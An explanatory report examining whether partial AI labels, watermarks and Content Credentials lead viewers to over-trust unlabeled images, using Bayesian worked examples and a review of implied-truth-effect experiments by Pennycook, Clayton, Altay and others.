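# Do partial watermarking and AI labels create false assurance about unlabeled content?

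## What do AI labels, watermarks and provenance records tell a viewer?

People often cannot tell AI-generated images, video, audio and text from human work, and companies and governments have responded largely by marking AI output. An AI label is a visible notice, such as the words "AI info" on a post, that AI created or altered the item. A watermark is a signal inside the content itself, usually imperceptible, that a matching detector can read. Content Credentials are signed metadata that record how a file was made and who edited it, attached under an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). All of these marks concern provenance (where an item came from and how it was made), which is separate from veracity (whether the claim it makes is true).

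Labels, watermarks and provenance records cover only some of the synthetic content that people see. Coverage is the share of synthetic items that carry a visible label when people see them. When coverage is low, labels could do some harm, because people who learn that AI images come with labels may assume an unlabeled image is real. Researchers worry about this false assurance, in which people trust unlabeled content more than coverage justifies.

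### From the model to the feed

When someone asks ChatGPT for a photorealistic picture of a flooded street, OpenAI attaches two signals to the file. The first, Content Credentials, is a record of the tool and the time, with a cryptographic signature that lets software confirm OpenAI issued it. The second is SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's technical account of the system, describes an encoder that adds the watermark to the finished picture and a decoder that checks for it. Because the encoder works after generation, it can mark the output of any company's model.

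OpenAI uses both Content Credentials and a watermark because they fail in different ways. A screenshot or file conversion can destroy the Content Credentials. The watermark may survive a screenshot, but it carries much less information, and heavy cropping or compression can make it undetectable.

Even an intact signal establishes less than a viewer might expect. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) presented the company's public checking tool as a help with the question "Was this generated with AI?" OpenAI promises less on its current help page, where it says that a detected signal means an OpenAI tool probably processed the content, but does not by itself show how much of the picture the tool generated. A genuine photograph uploaded for a small retouch could therefore carry the same signal as a wholly invented scene. OpenAI adds that the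 signals do not guarantee accuracy or the correct context.

Suppose the maker sends the image of the flooded street to a friend, who takes a screenshot and posts it on Facebook. Meta, which owns Facebook, adds an "AI info" label when its systems find an industry-standard signal that AI created an item, or when the uploader discloses it. Meta requires that disclosure for photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio but not for images, so the friend doesn't have to mention AI. Disclosure is a weak safeguard anyway, because the people likely to do the most harm with AI tools are unlikely to volunteer the information, as Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Labeling AI-Generated Content*.

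The screenshot has probably lost its Content Credentials. Its watermark may be intact, but that helps only if the platform runs the matching decoder. *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), from the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, describes Meta's automatic labeling as relying on metadata. If so, the picture appears in the feed without a label, even though OpenAI's checker might still recognize it.

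A platform could also run a classifier, a detector that looks for the statistical traces of image generators and doesn't need a deliberate mark. Classifiers return a probability, and they can miss the output of models they were not trained to detect. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that social media platforms used classifiers.

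A viewer can upload a suspicious file to OpenAI's checker. Google opened its own public site in October 2026. According to Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, the site covers content from Google's AI and from its industry partners' tools. Such sites suit a journalist with one doubtful picture but do little for someone scrolling through hundreds, who has to become suspicious before checking. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, warns that a "not detected" result does not rule out an OpenAI image that has lost its signals or an image from another company's model.

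AI tools can also be designed to let content keep an invisible watermark without a visible label. In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible mark from its AI content while the invisible SynthID stays in place, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*. Software with the right decoder can still identify such an image, but a person looking at it sees no mark. Bonk calls the visible mark a watermark too, and this loose usage is common. Wittenberg and colleagues note that the popular press has applied "digital watermarking" to metadata, hidden signals and visible labels alike. The distinction between visible and invisible marks is important to the question of false assurance because viewers can react only to what they see.

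### Four kinds of post

Experiments on AI labels need to keep provenance and veracity apart, and the cleanest way is to vary both. Höltervennhoff and colleagues built 24 social media posts, six for each combination of a human-made or AI-made image with a true or false claim. These are four of them:

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made image | A photograph of cars piled up in Valencia after the heavy rain of October 2024 | A photograph of a 2014 fire, with a caption about Sean "Diddy" Combs's California mansion burning down |
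| AI-made image | A picture of Paris streets full of garbage, with a caption about a three-week strike by garbage collectors | A picture of Disneyland under water, with a caption blaming Hurricane Milton |

A perfect AI labeling system would label only the two pictures in the bottom row. It would not distinguish the left column from the right. The photo of the burning mansion would correctly have no AI label, because a camera took it, but its caption would still be false.

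Höltervennhoff and colleagues did not find enough posts on fact-checking sites that paired an AI-made image with a true claim, so they took false posts with AI images and rewrote the captions to be true. One real case dates from June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, when Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. According to the Oversight Board, forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated, although an attack on the prison did take place.

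An AI label can remove a reason for believing something without giving any reason to believe the opposite. Viewers who learn that AI made the Evin video know that it isn't footage of the attack, so they can no longer treat it as proof. Whether someone attacked the prison has to be judged on other evidence.

Wittenberg and colleagues describe the same split as two goals that a labeling program might have: informing people how an item was made (process-based labels) and warning them that it may mislead (impact-based labels). They see practical reasons for choosing process-based labels, since a platform can often establish how an image was made more easily, and with less dispute, than whether a claim is true. In surveys that members of the team ran in the United States, Brazil, India, Mexico and China, people most consistently connected "AI-generated" with the use of AI, whether or not the content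 was misleading, whereas they connected "manipulated" and "deepfake" with misleading content, whether or not it was made with AI. Yet respondents reported that either kind of label would make them less confident that the events shown had happened. So people can understand that a label describes process and still treat it as a warning about truth.

The amount of AI in an item is also a poor measure of how deceptive it is. In 2024 Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on photographs whose owners had used an AI tool only for minor edits, such as extending a background. After complaints, Meta changed the wording to "AI info". *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* (Leibowicz, 2024) describes this episode and also gives the opposite example of a video of a president that could badly mislead people even though AI supplied only one word, a profanity.

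### What a missing label can mean

On 15 June 2025, two days into the same war, a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings and smoke, with text placing the scene in Haifa. The video drew more than 700,000 views and never got an AI label. The Oversight Board found that the uploader had not disclosed the use of AI and that Meta's systems could automatically label only still images. Six users filed nine reports about the post, but Meta's automated systems did not send it for human review. A misinformation classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers the day it appeared, but they never reviewed it. Meta's policy staff looked at the video only after the Board had taken up the case, and by then they thought it was too late for a label. The Board disagreed and ruled that the post should have carried Meta's "High Risk AI" label, which Meta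 reserves for AI content likely to deceive the public on an important matter.

A viewer in Haifa or anywhere else had no way to see any of this. The absence of a label looks the same whatever the reason for it, and there are at least five:

- A person made the item without AI. This is the reading that false assurance feeds on, and even where it is correct the caption may be false, as with the mansion fire.
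- Nobody checked the item, or the checking system did not handle that kind of media.
- The item once carried a mark and lost it in a screenshot, a conversion, an upload or a heavy edit.
- The generator never added a mark. The image may come from an older model or an unsupported product. It may also come from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.
- The platform had the information and did not show it on the post. Meta does this as a matter of policy with items that AI modified but did not create: the notice sits in a menu that the viewer has to open.

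How often each reason applies is an empirical question, and the mix differs between platforms and kinds of media. The Board noted with concern reports that only a portion of the output from Meta's own AI tools is properly labeled. Labeling should be easiest for this content, because Meta controls both the generator and the feed.

### The worry about unlabeled media

The concern is older than most platform labels for AI content. In May 2021, First Draft, a nonprofit that worked against online misinformation, began a two-part series on such labels by Shane, Saltz and Leibowicz. The first part, *From deepfakes to TikTok filters* (2021), surveyed how creators already disclosed AI. In the second, *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, they turned to risks and asked what labeling only a subset of AI media would do: "Will there be an 'implied un-manipulated effect'?" They adapted the phrase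 from the implied truth effect, in which fact-check warnings on some headlines increase belief in headlines without warnings. They offered no data on the question, which was one of many they raised about label design, along with concerns about forged labels and labels that people fail to notice.

By November 2023 Instagram, Google and TikTok had begun to explore labels, and Wittenberg and colleagues again raised the possibility, in an MIT policy brief, that putting AI labels on some media could make people more likely to believe that unlabeled media are real. They called this the "implied authenticity effect" and thought it a particular risk where no parallel system identifies and validates content made without AI. Unlabeled media would then include verified photographs, unverified photographs and fakes that the labeling missed. The brief presented the effect as a hypothesis, which Pawelczyk,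 Dimmery and Yan have since tested experimentally in *Implied Authenticity Effect*.

Some users' expectations of labels make it plausible that partial labeling creates false assurance about unlabeled content. Before running their experiment, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people from the EU and the United States. One participant liked labels because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". Many assumed that platforms would find AI images with detection software, and someone who believes that software checks every upload has a reason to trust unlabeled images. Few thought of metadata, which several platforms already used, and some were surprised at how easily it can be removed. Others worried that users would rely too much on a missing label. The sample is too small to show how common these beliefs are.

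In a hypothetical feed of 100 images, 60 are photographs and 40 are synthetic. The platform labels 10 of the synthetic images, for 25% coverage, and none of the photographs. Of the 90 unlabeled images, 60 (about 67%) are photographs.

A viewer who is 67% sure that an unlabeled image is a photograph is well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. A viewer who is 95% sure because the image has no label has false assurance. That confidence would be justified if the platform had labeled 37 of the 40 synthetic pictures in the feed. This viewer's perceived coverage, the coverage they believe the system has, is higher than its actual coverage.

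Discernment is something else. It measures how well people separate real from synthetic (or true from false), apart from any general lean toward belief or doubt. Suppose that Ana accepts 54 of the 60 photographs as real, but also 21 of the 30 unlabeled synthetic pictures. Ben is far more suspicious and accepts only 18 of the photographs and 3 of the synthetic pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues use a standard measure from signal detection theory, which they apply to true and false claims and which works the same way here:

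$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

$H$ is the share of real items that a person accepts, $F$ is the share of synthetic items they accept, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Discernment is $d'$, and lean is $c$, which is negative for people who accept things easily. Ana accepts 90% of real items and 70% of synthetic ones, while Ben accepts 30% and 10%. Both have a $d'$ of about 0.76, but $c$ is about −0.90 for Ana and +0.90 for Ben.

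Ana and Ben are therefore equally good at telling photographs from fakes, and differ only in how readily they believe an image is real. Counting correct answers would obscure this. Ana gets 63 of the 90 right and Ben gets 45, mostly because this feed happens to contain twice as many unlabeled photographs as unlabeled fakes. Labels that led people like Ben to respond like Ana would raise the number of correct answers in this feed, but would also lead them to accept seven times as many unlabeled fakes.

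## What should a viewer infer when a label is missing?

Someone who follows the news closely can reasonably think, "If the airport had closed this morning, I'd have heard," but someone who only checks the football scores can't. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* uses the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's notion of "epistemic coverage" to explain when such reasoning is reliable. Roughly, it works when a source reports most of the relevant events and rarely reports events that didn't happen.

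A missing AI label supports an inference of the same kind, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives its strength. Let $p$ be the share of items that the viewer believes are synthetic, $c$ the coverage of the labels, and $f$ the rate at which real items get an AI label by mistake. A synthetic item goes unlabeled with probability $1-c$ and a real item with probability $1-f$, so the odds that an unlabeled item is synthetic are

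$$\frac{P(\text{synthetic}\mid\text{no label})}{P(\text{real}\mid\text{no label})}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-c}{1-f}$$

The last fraction measures the evidence that a missing label provides. When $c$ and $f$ are equal, the fraction is 1 and a missing label provides no evidence either way. When $c$ is larger than $f$, as it is in any useful labeling system, the fraction is below 1 and a missing label is some evidence that the item is real.

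Suppose a feed has 1,000 items, of which 300 are synthetic ($p = 0.30$), and no real item is labeled ($f = 0$). If labels cover 33% of the synthetic items, 99 carry labels and 201 do not. The unlabeled pool is then 901 items, of which 201, or about 22%, are synthetic. A viewer who believes coverage is 90% expects only 30 synthetic items in an unlabeled pool of 730, and so puts the probability that an unlabeled item is synthetic at about 4%.

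The fall from 30% to 22% is justified because the labels removed 99 synthetic items from the unlabeled pool. The further fall from 22% to 4% is false assurance, which comes entirely from the viewer overestimating the labels' coverage. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) cautions that a missing mark does not certify that no AI contributed. It can still be weak evidence, so a viewer who ignored it would be slightly too suspicious.

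Partial coverage is also less reassuring than people might guess. At 50% coverage, about 18% of the unlabeled items in this feed are synthetic. Coverage has to reach about 88% before that share drops below 5%.

Setting $f$ to zero is a simplification, and its accuracy depends on the detector. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tested four variants of TrustMark, an image watermark, on images that had no mark. When the detectors looked for any valid message, they reported one in at least one of four attempts on 5.9% to 15.3% of the images. This happens because the detectors correct errors in the bits they read, which sometimes turns random noise into a valid message. If a platform applied AI labels at the top of that range, 107 of the 700 real items in the feed would get one, compared with 99 synthetic items. Most labels would be wrong, yet the probability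 that an unlabeled item is synthetic would rise only from 22% to 25%. False alarms therefore reduce the reliability of a label much more than they change what a viewer should infer from a missing one. They can also be avoided, since the detectors produced no false matches when they looked for a specific expected message.

### The model behind the implied truth effect

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) models the same inference for fact-check warnings on news headlines. The reader in the model starts with beliefs about whether a headline is true, how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it, and how likely they are to get it wrong if they do. The reader then updates by Bayes' rule. In the model, the reader trusts a headline less if it has a warning and more if it doesn't, whatever the values of those beliefs.

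A small example shows why. Suppose a reader faces 100 headlines and thinks that half are false, that fact-checkers have looked at 40 of them (20 true and 20 false), and that they make mistakes 5% of the time. The reader expects warnings on 19 of the false headlines and, by mistake, on one true headline. That leaves 80 headlines without warnings:

- 60 that nobody checked, of which 30 are false
- 20 that passed a check, of which one is false

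So 31 of the 80 headlines without a warning are false, and the reader's estimate of the chance that such a headline is false falls from 50% to 39%. The 60 unchecked headlines are no more accurate than before, but they seem more credible because the reader can't tell them apart from the 20 that passed. David Rand, who co-wrote the paper, told MIT News that a warning on some content makes people think that the rest "might have been checked and verified."

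This is the earlier formula with "false" in place of "synthetic." If $k$ is the chance of a check and $e$ the chance of an error, then $c = k(1-e)$ and $f = ke$. The result requires only that the reader believes that headlines are sometimes checked and that checkers are right more often than wrong. The size of the effect depends heavily on $k$. A reader who thinks fact-checkers look at 10% of headlines rather than 40% would lower the estimate only to 48%. Pennycook and colleagues note that the effect may be smaller if people believe most headlines go unchecked.

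In the model, marking the verified headlines as true removes the effect. The 20 headlines that passed are no longer unmarked, and the reader knows that nobody has checked the remaining 60. Half of those are false, so the reader's estimate goes back to 50%.

This solution assumes that checkers choose headlines without regard to whether they are true, but in practice fact-checkers tend to choose claims that look dubious. If their 40 checks covered 30 false headlines and 10 true ones, the unchecked pool would hold 40 true headlines and 20 false ones, and a reader would be right to trust an unmarked headline somewhat more than before. The equivalent for AI labels would be a mark on authentic photographs. By the same arithmetic, these marks would cancel the inference from a missing AI label only if they covered the same share of real items as AI labels cover of synthetic ones, which is 33% in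 the feed of 1,000 items. If only 5% of real items had the mark, an item with neither a mark nor a label would still have a 23% chance of being synthetic, barely different from the 22% chance without authenticity marks.

Pennycook and colleagues also found the implied truth effect in experiments. In the model, though, even a perfectly rational reader who knew exactly how many headlines fact-checkers had examined would show the effect. To establish false assurance, in their setting or with AI labels, an experimenter therefore has to show that belief in unmarked items rose by more than the true coverage warrants.

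### When labels raise suspicion

The examples so far hold $p$ fixed, but labels can change it. A person who thought AI images were rare, and then sees 10 labels in 100 posts, learns that they are not rare. This gives the person more reason to suspect an unlabeled image, which counteracts the reassurance from its missing label.

At 33% coverage, an unlabeled item looks as suspect as it did before the platform introduced labels if the viewer's estimate of $p$ rises from 30% to about 39%. If the estimate rises to 45%, the viewer would see a 35% chance that an unlabeled item is synthetic, up from 30% before labels. For a viewer who believes coverage is 90%, $p$ would have to reach about 81% before unlabeled items looked as suspect as they did at the start.

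How far labels should move $p$ depends, again, on coverage. Suppose that three viewers have no other information about the feed and each count 99 labels in 1,000 items:

| Believed coverage | Implied number of synthetic items | Implied chance that an unlabeled item is synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 110 | 1% |
| 33% (correct) | 300 | 22% |
| 20% | 495 | 44% |

The viewer who believes in 90% coverage is now even more overconfident than in the original example, because the small number of labels seems to show that there is little synthetic content. The viewer who thinks labels catch only a fifth of synthetic content takes the same 99 labels as a sign that there is much more of it unlabeled. So we can't predict from the labels alone whether they will reassure or alarm people.

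Some evidence suggests that related interventions have the alarming effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite Hoes and co-authors, who tested three strategies against misinformation. All three reduced belief in misinformation but also made participants more suspicious of authentic information. None of the strategies was an AI label, and participants could have become more suspicious without changing their estimate of how common fakes are.

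If AI labels make some people too trusting of unlabeled content and others too suspicious, an experiment could find no average change in trust even though the labels had strong effects. Asking participants how much of the synthetic content they think is labeled, and how much of the feed they think is synthetic, would help separate the two groups.

### Can accurate labels make a viewer less accurate?

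A viewer who knows the true values of $p$, $c$ and $f$ and updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect to become less accurate by taking labels into account. This follows from a result that Graham Oddie proved in 1997 and that Pettigrew (2024) presents in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage and I. J. Good with a related result about decisions, that free information never has negative expected utility for someone who updates by Bayes' rule. Graves extends that result to uncertain evidence, which would include a label half-noticed while scrolling.

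Oddie's theorem requires that the evidence be true and that exactly one possible piece of evidence hold in any situation. Labels meet both conditions because the evidence is whether an item has a label, and every item either has one or doesn't. This holds even when a label is mistaken, since it is still true that the label is there, and a viewer who knows $f$ has already allowed for mistakes.

Accuracy here can mean squared error, the quantity behind the widely used Brier score. A viewer who gives a 30% chance to "this is synthetic" has an error of $0.7^2 = 0.49$ if the item is synthetic and $0.3^2 = 0.09$ if it is real. Without labels, the expected error is $p(1-p)$. With labels, the viewer ends up with some new belief $q$, which differs between labeled and unlabeled items, and the expected error is the average of $q(1-q)$. For a viewer with the right values, $q$ averages out to $p$, so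 the improvement is

$$p(1-p)-E[q(1-q)]=E[q^2]-p^2=\mathrm{Var}(q)\ge 0$$

Labels can't make the expected error worse, because a variance can't be negative. They leave it unchanged only if they never change the viewer's mind.

The viewer still becomes less accurate about the 201 unlabeled synthetic items, because their estimate of the probability that each is synthetic falls from 30% to 22%. Pettigrew stresses that true evidence can mislead in a particular case, and that the theorem holds because gains elsewhere outweigh such losses in expectation. Here the gains come from the 99 labeled items and the 700 real ones.

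The table compares this viewer with one who overestimates coverage. Lower error is better, and the third column covers the same 901 items in every row.

| Viewer | Belief that an unlabeled item is synthetic | Average error on the 901 unlabeled items | Average error on all 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees no labels | 30% | 0.179 | 0.210 |
| Sees labels, knows coverage is 33% | 22% | 0.173 | 0.156 |
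| Sees labels, believes coverage is 90% | 4% | 0.206 | 0.186 |

False assurance makes the third viewer worse at judging unlabeled items than someone who sees no labels. Over the whole feed, though, the third viewer still does better, because the 99 labels are so informative. If actual coverage were below about 24% and the viewer still believed it was 90%, the labels would do more harm than good overall. Even at 33% coverage, the third viewer is worse off over the whole feed under the enhanced log score, which Pettigrew also discusses and which penalizes confident mistakes more severely.

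The theorem concerns what people should expect given their own beliefs, so it doesn't protect the third viewer. Someone who wrongly believes in 90% coverage fully expects labels to help. Such mistakes may well be common. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or stay silent. Senders tended to disclose good news and withhold bad news, so silence should have made receivers wary, but many were not skeptical enough unless they got repeated feedback. People scrolling through a feed rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out whether an unlabeled picture was synthetic.

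People who know that they misread missing labels might have a reason to avoid labels. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth points out that Good's argument assumes people are certain they will update correctly, and shows that without this certainty, a rational person sometimes has to turn down free and relevant information. For most viewers, learning how much AI content is actually labeled would be a better remedy than avoiding labels.

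Knowing what share of AI images are labeled is not enough to judge whether an unlabeled item's claim is true. The theorem applies to the chance that an item is synthetic. To apply it to the chance that the item's claim is false, a viewer also needs to know how often false claims carry labels and how often true ones do. Suppose that half of all claims are false, that AI images accompany 50% of false claims but only 20% of true ones, and that 33% of the AI images in each group are labeled. Labels then appear on 16.5% of false claims and 6.6% of true ones, so a missing label should lower the chance that a claim is false only from 50% to about 47%. Even when AI images accompany false claims far more often than true ones, as they do here, a missing label is very weak evidence that a claim is true. A viewer who treats "probably a real photograph" as "probably true" is much more reassured than the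 evidence justifies.

The argument also assumes the rates are fixed, but forgers have a reason to change them. Pettigrew notes that Savage's decision theory assumes act-state independence, meaning that a person's choice does not affect the state of the world. That is reasonable for one viewer looking at one label, but much less so for millions of viewers who come to rely on labels, because their trust makes an unlabeled fake more valuable to its maker. If forgers respond by avoiding labels and coverage drops from 33% to 10%, an unlabeled item in the example has a 28% chance of being synthetic, while viewers who learned the old rate still estimate 22%. The problem gets worse if coverage is lowest for the most deceptive content.

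Forgers could also exploit labels by disclosing only part of what they did. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which examines voluntary disclosure by creators, describes how an uploader could gain credibility by admitting to removing a small object from an image while concealing that AI generated the whole image. Honest creators might stop disclosing because they expect disclosure to make viewers trust them less. Some disclosures in the study were unreliable without any sign of deceit. For example, one creator reported "audio cleanup" on three posts that contained only images.

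## Do warnings on some false headlines make the others look truer?

Warnings on some false headlines made the other headlines look slightly truer in two experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, who named this the implied truth effect. They ran the first in the summer of 2017, when Facebook was tagging debunked stories as "disputed." In the second, in February 2019, they used a much more conspicuous warning and found a larger effect. Other researchers have looked for the effect without clearly finding it, but at least one of their experiments was too small to detect an effect the size of the 2017 one.

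### Belief in headlines without a warning

In Study 1, Pennycook and colleagues recruited 5,271 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and showed each one 24 political headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Twelve were true stories from mainstream outlets, and the rest were made-up stories that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked. Participants rated each claim's accuracy on a four-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate."

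A control group saw no warnings. For everyone else, six of the 12 false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers." The researchers split the false headlines into two sets of six and varied which set had the tags. The same false headline therefore appeared with a tag for some people, untagged among tagged headlines for others, and in a feed with no tags for the control group. Differences in its ratings must come from the tags.

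On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered belief in the headlines that carried it by 0.032 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.052). Belief in the untagged headlines in the same feeds rose by 0.011 (0.005 to 0.018), about a third as much. The control group rated 22.0% of the false headlines as accurate. People who had warnings in their feed rated 18.7% of the tagged false headlines and 22.9% of the untagged ones as accurate. For true headlines, which never had tags, the share rated as accurate rose from 53.0% to 54.2%.

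The rise was about the same for true and false headlines, so the warnings made people more inclined to judge untagged headlines true without changing how well they told true from false. Calculating $d'$ from these percentages gives about 0.85 for both the control group and untagged headlines in the warning group. The size of the effect also didn't depend on whether a headline suited the reader's politics.

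Accepting one extra false headline in every hundred or so is a very small effect. Pennycook and colleagues suspect that many participants didn't notice the tag or didn't understand it. When they asked some of the warning group what a missing tag meant, about half said that nobody had checked the headline yet, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified it, and 28.3% gave some other answer. If only a fifth of readers take a missing tag to mean that a headline was verified, the average effect will be small even if the effect on those readers is sizable.

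The researchers had preregistered a plan to average each person's ratings and compare the groups with t-tests. They switched to another analysis after learning that this method can produce biased results, but both methods led to the same conclusions. Participants also said whether they would share each story, and the effects on sharing were extremely small and not statistically significant. Rating each story's accuracy immediately before the sharing question may have distorted their answers.

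### Willingness to share

In Study 2, the researchers asked 1,568 participants only about sharing. All of them had a social media account and were willing to share political content. Each saw 32 headlines, half of them false. According to MIT News, one false headline was that Hillary Clinton had filed for divorce. On headlines with warnings, the researchers stamped "FALSE" in red across the picture instead of using a small tag. They also told participants that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines.

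In the warning group, 12 of the 16 false headlines were stamped "FALSE". A third group saw the same number of "FALSE" stamps, plus a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The table shows the share of headlines that people said they would consider sharing.

| | No stamps (control) | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
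| False headline, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headline, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headline, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

In the warning group, willingness to share rose by 6.4 percentage points for unstamped false headlines and by 3.6 points for true ones. This time the difference between these increases was statistically significant, though narrowly (p = 0.038). The gap between true and unstamped false headlines shrank from 11.1 points to 8.3, so people became less discerning about which unstamped headlines to share. Across all 16 false headlines, though, willingness to share fell from 29.8% to 21.1%, because three-quarters of them had a warning.

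The effect appeared even though the researchers had told the warning group that an unstamped headline could be one that Snopes had found true or one that Snopes had never checked. Afterward, 38.3% of the group still said that unstamped headlines had been checked and verified. Only 6.3% wrote in that such headlines could be either, as they had been told. Even if a platform tells users that unlabeled content may not have been checked, many of them may still assume that it was.

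In the third group, a missing stamp could only mean that a headline was unchecked. As the formal model predicts, the implied truth effect disappeared, and only 16.0% of this group thought that unstamped headlines had been verified. But this group was less willing than the control group to share unstamped headlines, whether true or false (p = 0.003). The model doesn't predict this reversal, which Pennycook and colleagues take as a sign that people consider more than accuracy when they share. Someone worried about their reputation, for example, might pass over an unchecked story when verified ones are available.

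### How much extra trust was justified?

Untagged headlines in these experiments were more likely to be true. Half of all the headlines in Study 1 were false, but among the untagged headlines in the warning group, only six of 18 (33%) were false in Study 1 and four of 20 (20%) in Study 2. A reader who knew this should have doubled the odds that an untagged headline was true in Study 1 and quadrupled them in Study 2, but acceptance of untagged headlines in Study 1 rose by about one percentage point.

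Pennycook and colleagues showed an implied truth effect but did not show false assurance. If anything, participants in Study 1 gave too little weight to a missing warning. The harm was that people became more likely to believe or share the false headlines that carried no warning.

On a real platform the same reaction could be badly mistaken, because far fewer false posts get a warning. *Fact-check?* (2026) covers 19,042 posts on X that users had asked the chatbot Grok to verify. Community Notes, which are corrections that X's users write and rate, appeared on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Grok's verdicts are an imperfect standard, but if they are taken as correct, a missing note is very weak evidence that a post is true. By Bayes' rule, a reader who thought a post had a 50% chance of being false should lower that to 49% after seeing no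 note.

Low coverage also affects whether warnings help overall. Quartz's *The risk of putting warning labels on election misinformation* reported disagreement over whether warnings change the total spread of misinformation on a platform, even though other studies show that they sharply reduce engagement with the stories that carry them. The arithmetic is simple. If warnings reduce belief in tagged false headlines by $w$ and raise belief in untagged ones by $u$, then tagging a share $t$ of false headlines changes average belief in false headlines by

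$$(1-t)\,u - t\,w$$

This is zero when $t = u/(u+w)$. The break-even point is about 26% with the estimates from Study 1 and about 32% with the sharing figures for false headlines in Study 2. Pennycook and colleagues put it at roughly one-third. If X's users reacted to a missing note as strongly as Study 2 participants reacted to a missing stamp, 7% coverage would increase average willingness to share false posts by about five percentage points.

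That condition may well not hold, since participants in Study 2 were told that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and people who think that most posts go unchecked should react less. The effect depends on whether people think fewer posts are checked when fewer actually are. The experiments described here can't settle that, because none of them put warnings on fewer than half of the false items.

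A final count of tagged stories overstates coverage because warnings take time to appear. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked Facebook email from 2017 that said the "disputed" tag took more than three days to appear after fact-checkers had disputed a story. Until then, the story circulated without a tag among others that had one. They also point out that fact-checkers usually reserve warnings for blatant fabrications, so slanted accounts of real events could gain credibility from the warnings on fabricated stories.

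### Experiments that did not clearly find the effect

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) reports a test for the same spillover, run in May 2017 with 2,994 people, also from Mechanical Turk. A control group saw no headlines, and everyone else saw nine, six of them false. Some groups saw four of the six false headlines with a tag that read either "Disputed" or "Rated false" by Snopes and PolitiFact, another fact-checking site.

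The tags worked better here than in Study 1. Without them, participants accepted 29% of the false headlines as accurate, compared with 19% of those tagged "Disputed" and 16% of those tagged "Rated false." Clayton and colleagues suggest that the tags may have worked better because their participants had already judged the truth of several political statements, and so may have realized that the researchers were testing their ability to spot falsehoods.

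Belief in untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 points on the four-point scale in the "Disputed" groups and by 0.04 in the "Rated false" groups, and neither change was statistically significant. The effect in Study 1 was similar, at about 0.03 on the same scale, but the estimate was more precise. The confidence interval for the "Disputed" groups, from −0.07 to 0.11, is more than four times as wide as the one in Study 1. Clayton and colleagues say they could not have detected an effect this small, so their result is inconclusive and shouldn't count as a failed replication.

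Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) also found no spillover in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*. They showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. Two of the three groups saw four of the false posts with a comment from another user debunking them. In one of these groups, the comments linked to a news organization's fact-check.

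The table compares the three experiments that measured belief, in points on a four-point accuracy scale. The ranges for Altay and colleagues cover the three countries.

| Experiment | Kind of warning | False items with a warning | Change for those items | Change for the other false items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, Study 1 | "Disputed" tag | 6 of 12 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| Clayton and colleagues | "Disputed" tag | 4 of 6 | −0.24 | +0.02 (not significant) |
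| Clayton and colleagues | "Rated false" tag | 4 of 6 | −0.34 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Altay and colleagues | User comment | 4 of 6 | −0.01 to −0.08 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Altay and colleagues | User comment with link | 4 of 6 | −0.07 to −0.16 | −0.06 (not significant) |

The comments that Altay and colleagues tested barely reduced belief in the posts they corrected, so a spillover a third of that size would have been almost impossible to detect. There is also less reason to expect a spillover from a stranger's comment than from a fact-checker's tag. The tag implies that someone is checking the posts in the feed, so a reader can wonder whether the next one has been checked yet.

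The share of false items with a warning doesn't explain the pattern. Clayton and colleagues and Altay and colleagues marked two-thirds of the false items, a larger share than in Study 1, and found no clear effect. In both experiments, 67% of all the items were false but only 40% of the unmarked ones were, so a well-informed reader would have trusted the unmarked items considerably more. Most participants apparently reasoned this way only weakly or not at all.

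Visibility is a more likely explanation for the larger effect. When Pennycook and colleagues replaced the small tag with a red stamp, the share of people who believed that unmarked headlines had been verified rose from 21.5% to 38.3%. But Study 2 also differed from Study 1 in how it explained the fact-checking, the share of false headlines with a warning, the outcome it measured and the type of participant. Any of these could have made the effect larger. The two effects are also hard to compare, because Study 1 found a one-point effect on belief and Study 2 found a 6.4-point effect on willingness to share.

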